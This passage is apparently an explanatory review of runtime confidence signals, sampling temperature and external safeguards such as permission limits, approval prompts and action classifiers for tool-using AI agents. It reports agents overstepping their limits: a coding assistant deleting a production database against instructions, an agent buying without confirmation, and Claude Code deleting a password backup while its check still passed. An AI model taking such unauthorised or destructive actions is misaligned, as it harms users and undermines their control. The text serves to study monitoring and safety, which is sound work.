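# Whether confidence signals and sampling settings make AI agents safe to act

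## What the signals, settings and safeguards are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command until it has finished. The tools can be a file system, a customer database, an e-mail account or a payment service, so a wrong step changes something outside the conversation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

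Some developers hope to catch such actions by monitoring the probabilities the model assigns to its words or the confidence it reports, or to prevent them by making its choices less random. Others rely on rules, human approval and records outside the model. These approaches are easier to compare once we know where in an agent's working cycle each one acts and what it measures.

### From a request to an action

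Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness, a program around the model, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools and their arguments, a note on the current folder, and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the service that runs the model. The service converts the text into tokens (numbered pieces of text, often a word or part of one), the model produces new tokens one after another, and the service turns these back into text. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured command made up of a tool name and its arguments.

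In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model produces a call to the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, which displays the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message without a tool call. The whole sequence of messages, calls and results is the agent's trajectory.

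The model only produces text. After it finishes writing a tool call, the harness carries out the action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

Two of the safeguards apply while the model is still writing. Temperature is a sampling setting that makes the model's choice of tokens more or less random. A runtime signal is a number that software reads from the running model to estimate whether an action is wrong or unsafe. A signal can stop an action only if someone picks a threshold and makes the harness wait for the number before it runs the command. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) object to confidence scores that arrive only at the last step, because by then an early mistake has already spread.

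Other checks can run after the model finishes writing a tool call and before the call is executed. A permission limit is a rule outside the model that determines which actions the agent can carry out. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action. An action classifier is a separate model that reads the proposed action in context and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes all three in one coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or edits files. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic documents that even in auto mode, a rule that denies an action or requires a person's approval takes effect before the classifier sees the call. The classifier doesn't check tools that only read files, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control.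 Shell commands and web requests are among the calls it does check. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

A permission limit may not cover every tool an agent can use. Bolin notes that in Codex, the sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) covers the built-in shell tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

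An action log is a record, kept by the surrounding system, of what the agent did and what resulted. Making it complete takes some work. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded shell commands with a wrapper outside the agent, but this missed files read or edited with the agents' internal tools, which never pass through the shell. So they also recorded each agent's own stream of events and took snapshots of the file system before and after every run. Because a log records an action after it happens, it cannot stop the action, but it can help people find out what happened and perhaps undo it.

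### Temperature

At each position the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), on randomness in AI agents, sets out how these scores become probabilities through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

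$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the scores unchanged. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, says that a temperature near zero makes the choice almost deterministic, and a very high one makes all tokens almost equally likely. Developers can also skip sampling and always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding and usually labelled "temperature 0". Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so lowering it favours whichever of two actions already scored higher, whether that action is good or bad.

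### The signals

Token probability is the probability the model gave to each token, or piece of text, it produced. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) combines these into one number for a whole tool call by either multiplying them or taking their geometric mean. For a call of ten tokens, each with probability 0.95, the product is about 0.60 and the geometric mean is 0.95. The product gives long commands lower scores just for being long. The geometric mean avoids this, but it can hide one doubtful token, such as a digit in an account number, among many high-probability ones.

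Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next tokens, including those the model did not choose. Its formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 when two tokens have half each, and 2 when four tokens share it equally. High entropy doesn't necessarily mean that the model is about to make an error. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step often has several valid actions, and entropy alone can't distinguish a model that lacks the right answer from one with three good options.

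Stated confidence is the chance of success the agent reports when asked. Bouchard and Chauhan show the model its own transcript and ask it to say yes or no to whether the run succeeded, and to give the probability that its answer is right. In a variant, they use the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

Rerun agreement is how often repeated runs of the same task lead to the same actions or outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan compare one run with three others, using several measures. One is the overlap between the kinds of action in each run. Suppose the original run looked up an order, looked up a customer and issued a refund, and the rerun looked up an order, issued a refund and sent a message. They share two of four kinds of action, so their agreement is 0.5. This measure ignores the actions' arguments, so two runs that refund different customers can agree perfectly. For another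 measure, a separate model reads both transcripts and judges whether the runs reached the same outcome.

An agent's runs can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds.

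An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal numerical states. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes as a diagnostic, freezing a model and testing what information a simple linear formula could recover from its states. Others later used probes as safety monitors, for instance to detect deceptive intent. What a probe detects depends on its training examples. Unlike the other signals, a probe can be trained on examples labeled by whether the action was dangerous, as well as by whether it was wrong.

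The signals differ in how much computation and access they require. Oh and colleagues count token probabilities as needing no extra computation, but many of the strongest models do not reliably expose them. Reruns work with any model but take a great deal of computation on long tasks. If the agent spends money or deletes data, reruns also need a disposable copy of its environment, or each one will repeat the spending or deletion. Stated confidence takes little computation and is widely available, but it has little theory behind it, and Oh and colleagues argue that it tends to inflate as an agent's context fills up. Probes need access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service generally do not have.

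### One step and a whole trajectory

All of these numbers can describe a single action or an entire run, and uncertainty about the one is a different quantity from uncertainty about the other. Oh and colleagues give a formulation that keeps them apart. At turn $i$ the agent takes an action $A_i$ and receives an observation $O_i$, such as a database record or a customer's reply. The environment state $E_i$ consists of the conversation so far and the contents of the database, which the agent can see only in part, through its tools. The starting point is a task specification $E_0$ and the user's first request $O_0$. Writing $U$ for uncertainty and $\mathcal{F}_{\leq T}$ for a trajectory of $T$ turns (here $T$ counts turns and has nothing to do with temperature), they obtain

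$$U(\mathcal{F}_{\leq T}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i)\right]$$

The total uncertainty is the uncertainty in the task and the request plus, for each turn, the uncertainty about the action and the uncertainty about what it returns. The terms add up this way when $U$ is entropy or the negative logarithm of a probability, because both follow a chain rule.

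The agent's token probabilities cover only one of these terms, the one for its own actions. They don't measure how ambiguous the request was, or how likely the customer or the database was to return something else. Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate the observation term for a simulated customer, but its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that was writing the customer's messages.

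Researchers often score a run by the average over its turns, its least confident turn or its last turn instead of the sum, and these can rank the same runs differently. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show how multiplying the steps' chances of success, which looks more principled, can fail. In their example, a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, so 50% is the correct confidence for each. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need the same coin to land heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. An agent's steps are dependent in a similar way, since each builds on the output of earlier ones. Retries add a further complication, because an agent that notices a failed call and repeats it can still finish the task.

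### How to grade a signal

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Suppose an agent issues 100 refunds, 10 of them are wrong, and a score assigns every refund a 10% chance of being wrong. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which refunds to hold back, because any threshold stops all 100 or none. Lin and colleagues make the same point about constant predictions in general.

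Another score gives 20 of the refunds a 40% chance of being wrong and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. Eight of the 20 and two of the 80 turn out wrong, so this score is also perfectly calibrated, but it separates riskier refunds from safer ones. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counted as half. The 10 wrong refunds and 90 correct ones form 900 pairs. The wrong refund has the higher score in 624 pairs and the same score in 252, so the AUROC is (624 + 126) / 900, or about 0.83. The constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect ranking would have an AUROC of 1.0.

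If the harness holds back the 20 doubtful refunds, it catches eight of the ten wrong ones and delays 12 of the 90 correct ones. The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that a detector flags, is 12 in 90, or about 13%. Even at this rate, 12 of the 20 alarms are false, and alarms accumulate over a long task.

Doubling every probability in the better score, to 80% and 5%, would ruin its calibration but would not change the AUROC or the false alarms. Calibration and AUROC therefore can't replace each other, so Rabanser and colleagues report calibration and discrimination, their word for this kind of sorting, separately.

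### Mistaken actions and harmful ones

So far, a "wrong" action has meant only an erroneous one, which fails to do what the task required. A harmful action causes damage or exceeds what the user authorised, whether or not it completes the task.

An agent asked to refund a customer called Maria Lopez might find two people of that name in the database and send the money to the wrong one. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) examines errors of this type, in which the agent acts on the wrong record, and assigns each task a risk level based on how much harm a mix-up would do. The refund would be both erroneous and harmful, because the money would go to a stranger. If the agent only searched for the wrong Maria Lopez, the error would be harmless.

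Qu and colleagues describe a case in which an agent completed its task but did more than the user had authorised. The user asked it to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one was a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would remove the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, and the automatic check passed because the rubbish was gone. Qu and colleagues call an action "overeager" if it lies outside what the request explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a place on a list of sensitive locations, whether or not the task is completed. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "overeager behavior" from "honest mistakes", such as mistaking a shared resource for a private test copy.

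Even for plain errors, the safety of an action depends on how much damage a failure would do as well as how likely it is. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, a search that is easy to repeat and a transfer that is irreversible. A rule based only on uncertainty treats them alike. In the paper's simulation, a system that chose which actions to check by uncertainty alone let through harmful side effects in 14.75% of trajectories, against 5.82% for a system that multiplied uncertainty by the size of the possible damage. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each check works, so the figures support the reasoning more than they predict results for real agents. Weighting by damage also still requires an estimate of the probability of failure.

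A measure of doubt might well catch the refund. With two plausible customer numbers in the prompt, the model's probability may split between them, which raises the entropy at that point, and reruns may pay different people. The deletion gives such a measure nothing to detect, because removing files is the obvious response to a request to tidy up. Reruns may well remove the same files, and an agent that reports a 95% chance of completing the task could be quite right. The usual way of grading signals adds to the problem. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, test whether a score predicts a benchmark's verdict of success or failure. But *SNARE* (2026), another study of overeager coding agents, observes that task-completion benchmarks count runs with unauthorised side effects as successes. A confidence score that predicted such a benchmark's verdicts perfectly would therefore rate the destructive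 clean-up highly.

This reasoning could be wrong in either case. If the agent looked up the wrong Maria Lopez three steps earlier, the wrong number is already in its prompt, and the model may copy it with near-total confidence. In the deletion case, a model might split its probability between deleting the password file and asking about it, so entropy would rise when a check was needed. A probe trained on examples of dangerous actions need not depend on uncertainty. Tests therefore need to show whether each safeguard reacts to the mistaken refund, the unauthorised deletion or neither, whether it reacts before the command runs, how many acceptable actions it delays, and whether it prevents the harm.

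## Confidence scores tested on customer-service and function-calling agents

Researchers developed token probability, stated confidence and rerun agreement as confidence scores for models that answer one question at a time. An agent handling a customer's request may take a dozen turns or more, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether the three scores can still distinguish successful runs from failed ones on such agents.

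### Five models and 478 tasks

The experiments used 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4 (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), which tests whether an agent calls the right functions with the right arguments. The other tasks came from τ²-bench, in which a second language model simulates a customer: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecom. Five models acted as the agent: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. None is among today's strongest models. Success rates ranged from 5% (gpt-oss-20b on BFCL-v4) to 80% (Qwen3.5-9B on telecom).

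The agent ran each task once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7. The scores were tested on how well they predicted whether the run at temperature 0 had succeeded. The other three runs were used only to measure agreement.

In retail and airline tasks, τ²-bench compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and only an exact match passes. An agent that issues the right refund but also cancels an unrelated order therefore fails. In telecom, the benchmark mostly checks a list of conditions on the final state, so an extra change can go undetected if no condition covers it. Every domain records only a pass or a fail, so an agent that did nothing and an agent that cancelled the wrong flight both count as failures. The results therefore can't show whether a confidence score is better or worse at catching harmful failures than other failures.

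### From token probabilities to a score for the run

Suppose a tool call has three tokens, with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. Their product, which Bouchard and Chauhan call the sequence probability, is about 0.58. The per-token (geometric) mean is the cube root of that product, about 0.835. A harness that holds back any call scoring below 0.8 would stop this one if it used the product but run it if it used the mean. In longer calls, a single doubtful token has little effect on the mean. With nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.55, the product is 0.45 and the mean is 0.96.

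Both numbers measure how predictable the call was, given the text before it. Much of a tool call is predictable whatever the agent is doing, because the tool's format fixes the brackets and argument names. The target can be predictable too. If an agent has already looked up the wrong Maria Lopez, it only has to copy her number, so the mistaken refund can get a high score.

Bouchard and Chauhan tried four ways of combining the scores of single turns into one score for the whole run: taking the first turn's score, the last turn's, the lowest, or the average. For three turns that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, these rules give 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.73 respectively. All four seem reasonable, and the theory of single answers doesn't favour any of them.

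The results varied widely with how the scores from individual turns were turned into one score for the run. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, sequence probability (the product of the token probabilities) had an AUROC of 0.23 when taken from the first turn, 0.42 from the last, 0.50 from the lowest-scoring turn and 0.73 when averaged across turns. An AUROC above 0.5 means that successful runs tended to get higher confidence. Averaging across turns doesn't work in general. For the same model and tasks, averaging the per-token mean instead of the product gave 0.34, and averaging the product for GPT-4o-mini gave 0.38.

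A score of 0.23 is worse than no score, because a developer who used it to stop doubtful runs would stop successful ones more readily than failed ones. Reversing the score would give 0.77, but the developer would first need a set of runs with known outcomes to discover that it needed reversing. The reversal also wouldn't carry over to GPT-4o-mini, for which the same first-turn score was 0.61. Of the 240 combinations of token score, model and domain in the main comparison, 91 fell below 0.5, but many of those could be noise, since only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5.

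### Results for the three families

Self-assessment takes one extra query after the agent's last action. The model is told to count wrong arguments, skipped confirmations and actions nobody asked for as failures, so in principle the query covers overreach as well as error. Rerun agreement takes three extra runs. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the runs by their actions, their closing messages, or their outcomes as judged by another model.

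The table gives the average AUROC of the best score of each kind across the combinations of model and domain, and the highest single result.

| Kind of score | Extra runs per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of actions | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of closing messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
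| Agreement of outcomes | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These averages overstate how well the scores would perform in practice, because they use whichever variant did best in each setting, and a developer would have to choose one beforehand. The overstatement is greatest for token probability, which had a dozen variants compared with two for self-assessment. On the three τ²-bench domains, the best single token-probability variant averaged only 0.53.

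The estimates are also very uncertain. Bouchard and Chauhan resampled the tasks 1,000 times to get 95% intervals, which typically extended about 0.10 either side of the estimate, and about 0.17 in the eight combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the gap was clearly different from zero only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.868 against 0.430).

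An AUROC can be converted into a false-alarm rate by assuming that the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves with equal spread. Under that assumption, a score with an AUROC of 0.70 that catches 80% of the failures also flags about 54% of the successes. At 0.868, the best result for agreement of outcomes, a score that catches the same share of failures flags about 23% of the successes. These figures are rough because real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but a harness that stopped for approval on half of all good runs would be very tiresome to use.

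In an appendix, Bouchard and Chauhan report perhaps the most awkward comparison for all these methods. They counted the agent's turns and treated longer runs as more likely to fail. Over the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain, their figures for this count average about 0.66. On airline tasks, the count beat every token-probability score in the main comparison for all five models, and it beat the best agreement score for three of the five. Long runs often go badly, and counting turns detects this without access to the model. Like the other scores in the study, however, the count describes a run that has already ended, when any refund or cancellation has already gone through. Finding out how early in a task confidence becomes informative would require experiments that score unfinished runs.

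Self-assessment did best on BFCL-v4, where the probability the model gave to "True" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model. On airline tasks, the same method's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. The model's competence doesn't seem to explain the difference. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both completed 74% of the airline tasks, but their AUROCs were 0.36 and 0.66, respectively.

Failed runs can also agree with one another, which makes agreement between reruns a weaker confidence signal when an agent fails often. Across τ²-bench, the comparing model labeled the outcomes the same in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs in which only one did, and 40% of pairs in which both failed. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most of the comparisons there were between two failures, and the AUROC for outcome agreement fell to 0.34.

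Bouchard and Chauhan warn that using a confidence score as a safety gate without first validating it for the specific model and domain could give false assurance and let confident but wrong changes through. They did not test whether stopping an agent when its score is low improves outcomes.

### Deciding when a call is worth the risk

A harness that acts on a confidence score needs a threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Choosing one on that basis requires probabilities that match actual success rates, which good ranking doesn't guarantee. On telecom tasks, MiniMax-M3's self-assessments had a respectable AUROC of 0.73, but the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate was 51 percentage points.

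Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *MICE for CATs*. They used model-internal confidence estimators (MICE) to estimate the chance that a single tool call was correct before the call ran. A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B, and normally only the last layer's result becomes output. Subramani and colleagues also converted the state at every earlier layer into text, a technique called the logit lens. The text was gibberish in the early layers and grew closer to the final call in later ones.

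They measured how similar each layer's text was to the finished call. They then trained a small classifier on 1,500 calls marked correct or incorrect, using these similarities and the product of each call's token probabilities as inputs. They reasoned that a call that takes shape gradually deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly in the last few layers. The similarities added information, but in the best-performing version the token probability was still about three times as important as any other input.

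To judge whether the resulting confidence was useful, they devised a measure called expected tool-calling utility. A correct call that the agent carries out earns 1 credit, holding back earns 0, and a wrong call costs $c$ credits. If the call has probability $p$ of being correct, carrying it out has an expected value of

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when a mistake loses as many credits as a success gains ($c = 1$), and 0.9 when it loses nine times as many. A call with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.6 credits on average in the first setting, so the agent should go ahead, but loses 1 credit on average in the second, so the agent should hold back. An agent with a badly calibrated score loses credits even if the score ranks calls well, because it puts calls on the wrong side of the threshold.

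Subramani and colleagues tested three Llama models on 750 synthetic requests covering 50 tools. With Llama 3 8B and $c = 1$, raw token probability earned 0.015 credits per request. A simple correction, which replaced each raw score with the success rate of training examples with similar scores, earned 0.033, and MICE earned 0.100. With $c = 9$, raw probability lost 0.323 credits per request, the corrected score earned exactly 0, and MICE earned 0.024.

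An agent that never acts also earns 0, so at high risk the correction made the agent safe mainly by stopping it from acting. MICE found a few calls worth making, but the gain was small. The low-risk results imply that the model got about 42% of its calls right, so a perfect estimator would have earned about 0.42 credits per request at any level of risk. With $c = 9$, MICE's advantage over the corrected scores was statistically significant for two of the three models. On tools missing from its training data, the classifier did only about as well as the corrected scores.

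The test used one dataset, counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference call, and penalised every mistake equally within a setting. Subramani and colleagues' examples show why equal penalties are too crude. If someone asks how many grand slams Serena Williams has won and the agent looks up Venus, the user gets a wrong number. If someone asks it to remove `slash.txt` and it runs `rm -rf /`, the user loses the whole file system. They note that a careful developer would set penalties for each action, much as a system that weights uncertainty by possible damage does. Even then, the classifier learns only whether a call is correct, and it has no examples of calls that do what the user asked but also exceed what the user authorised.

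### Tools that make an agent more or less confident

Stated confidence also depends on what the agent has been doing. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. One answered from memory, one was prompted to use a tool, and one had gone through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to use the tool well. They then averaged the confidence each version stated on questions that all three got wrong.

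Training with web search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers from 0.88 without the tool to 0.95 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and from 0.86 to 0.97 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Search also made the model more accurate, increasing the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%. With a code interpreter, confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 to 0.87 on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 0.97 to 0.89 on another set of mathematics problems.

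Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that search returns noisy text, which can look like support for a wrong answer, while code either runs or fails and so corrects the model. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because it paired search with factual questions and the code interpreter with mathematics. Even with the code interpreter, the model was still about 87% confident in its wrong answers.

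It is unclear whether a customer-service agent would belong with the web-search agents or the code-interpreter agents. Xuan and colleagues group queries to outside services with web search, and SQL, the standard language for querying databases, with the code interpreter. An agent could fetch the same customer record either way. Neither kind of tool would necessarily expose a mix-up between two customers, because a database returns the wrong person's record without an error. This is an inference, because Xuan and colleagues tested only questions with answers to look up or calculate, and their agents changed no records.

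Xuan and colleagues also tried to reduce the overconfidence by training the agent with rewards for honest confidence as well as for right answers. An existing reward of this type gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between that score and the stated confidence. A correct answer stated with zero confidence therefore earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer stated with zero confidence. Their version always rewards a correct answer more than a wrong one. A correct answer earns at least 1, and more if the agent was confident, while a wrong answer earns at most 0, and less if the agent was confident. Training with such rewards cut calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, with accuracy close to that of agents trained for accuracy alone. Only developers who can retrain the model can use this remedy.

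### Reruns that repeat the damage

Bouchard and Chauhan could rerun every task because the databases and the customers were simulated. A company can copy its database, but real customers won't want to have the same conversation four times. Three extra runs also quadruple the agent's work and account for nearly all the expense, since the model that compares the outcomes adds only $0.002 per task. The reruns can prevent mistakes only if they finish before the original run takes its first irreversible step.

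A safer variant is to ask the model for its next action several times without carrying any of them out. Bouchard and Chauhan tested this on GPT-4o-mini's airline runs. They drew five alternatives at each of 647 decision points and checked how often these matched the action the agent had taken. The best AUROC was 0.588. Full reruns reached 0.647 for the same model and tasks, but with an interval from 0.461 to 0.810, so the experiment is too small to show how much worse the safer variant performs. The safer variant does have less information to use, because it never observes what the alternative actions would have led to.

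### Closed models that withhold token probabilities

Token probabilities avoid these problems, but many developers can't get them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says requests to GPT-6 models must leave out the option for token probabilities unless the developer sets reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting. GPT-6 Luna and some other models do, but it switches off reasoning. Even then, the probabilities may not cover tool calls. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main API, describes the option as adding probabilities to the assistant's messages, and tool calls are separate items in the output.

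Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for token probabilities as "ignored" and the corresponding response field as "always empty". On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those models had stopped returning the probabilities, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to the reply, this is intended, and the 3.X models no longer return them. New users can't fall back on 2.5 Flash, because in September 2026 Google limited access to the 2.5 models to people who had already been using them.

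Bouchard and Chauhan had a related problem. The usual tool-calling interfaces didn't provide comparable probabilities across their five models, so they had each agent write its actions as plain text. In a check with GPT-4o-mini on retail tasks, this made little difference to agreement of outcomes, which had an AUROC of 0.759 with text and 0.761 with the usual interface. They couldn't run the same check on token probabilities because the usual interface didn't provide them.

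## Predicting failure during long research and coding tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan scored customer-service runs after the runs had ended. A warning is more useful while the agent is still working, because the harness can then stop the run or call in a person. In 2026 several groups tested how early such warnings become reliable, mostly on agents that research obscure questions or repair software. They counted a run as failed if it gave a wrong answer, produced code that failed its tests or left the task unfinished. They did not measure whether the agent damaged anything along the way.

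### Confidence during web research

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model had a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The models answered 200 questions from BrowseComp (facts that take persistent searching to find), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every call, and the researchers also computed entropy and similar scores from the models' token probabilities.

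At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through or reached 0.70 by 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

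Suppose a harness flags every run in which the agent's confidence is below 90%. Halfway through, this rule catches 96% of the runs that will fail, but only 64% of the flagged runs fail, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs. These averages imply that the rule also flags about 88% of the runs that will succeed. At the last step, the rule catches 76% of the failures and flags about 17% of the successful runs.

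Confidence was a weak signal early in a run and a strong one at the end under all three prompts that Li and colleagues tried. Their main prompt asked how likely the next action was to find relevant information. The other two, tested on one model, asked about the final answer, so the wording of the main prompt may not explain the weak early results. A live monitor would also face a problem that their analysis avoids, because the halfway point of a run can't be identified until the run ends.

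### Path switching

For one BrowseComp question, an agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched twice for headmasters who became ambassadors, stating 70% and then 65% confidence. It then searched for headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize (60%), and next combined the Nobel and ambassador clues (55%). That fourth search led to Francis L. Bartels. The agent opened his Wikipedia page with 85% confidence, made two more checks and finished with the right answer at 95%. A harness that stopped any run below 60% would have ended this one just before the fourth search.

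Li and colleagues call these changes of direction path switching. Early confidence applies to a line of search the agent may soon abandon, so it has little bearing on the final answer. They searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found switches in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. This method missed about a quarter of the switches in a sample they checked by hand, so the real number is probably higher.

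The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern held for easy, medium and hard questions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence. The pattern is also of limited use for monitoring, because a monitor cannot tell at the time whether a switch will be the last.

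Early confidence did better on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its AUROC halfway through a run was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Only half of the runs contained a switch. Li and colleagues suggest that commands which create or change files make it harder to change direction, so an early judgement stays relevant for longer. This is somewhat encouraging for agents that act on files and databases, although some of the difference could come from variation in task difficulty.

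They also compared two ways of using low confidence. One makes the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence drops below 80% during a run. The other restarts the task if the agent gives a final answer with less than 90% confidence, and tells it that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten runs in total. In both, the harness acts on the confidence score, which matters because an agent may go ahead even when its confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models tested and on all three research benchmarks.

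Restarting suits research because searches have no side effects to undo. A warning at the final step comes too late if the agent has already sent a refund to the wrong customer.

Watching an agent's behaviour may give earlier warning of failure than asking how confident it is. In a small test, Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, look for repeated failed searches and similar patterns in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's judgements had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence did better, with 0.93 against the monitor's 0.81.

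### A baseline that knows only the step number

Long runs often fail, as the turn counts on Bouchard and Chauhan's airline tasks suggested. Lin and colleagues tested whether stated confidence helps predict failure beyond what run length already predicts. Their baseline was a simple statistical model, fitted to other runs, that used only the number of steps the agent had taken so far. They excluded the run's final length because it would reveal much of the outcome.

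On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents had up to 50 steps to complete a chore, the step-number baseline predicted failure much better than the agent's stated chance of success. For Qwen3.5-9B, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.755, against 0.533 for stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, so higher stated confidence went with failure. The step number works well here because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit.

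Results on HotpotQA questions were different. With Qwen2.5-32B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.591 and the step number 0.562, a difference too small to establish with 300 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually finished in two or three steps, so the step number was no better than guessing, and stated confidence ranked the runs better. A developer would therefore have to test whether confidence is worth collecting for each model and task.

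In all four combinations of model and task, the agents were overconfident late in the run. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on ALFWorld were about 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Averaging over the whole run would partly cancel these errors and hide the overconfidence when a warning matters most.

Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld's planning program, which calculates how many actions remain, to find the first step that moved an agent away from its goal. In runs with such an error, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both agents stated about 85% confidence in the action they were taking. The agent later got back to where it had been in roughly 60% of these runs, but no more than 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps used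 to undo the mistake.

### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated trajectory

If an agent's confidence in each step matched its actual success rate, a developer might hope to multiply these numbers and get the chance that the whole run succeeds. The example of two steps that depend on the same coin showed that this can fail. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps. If they succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

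$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

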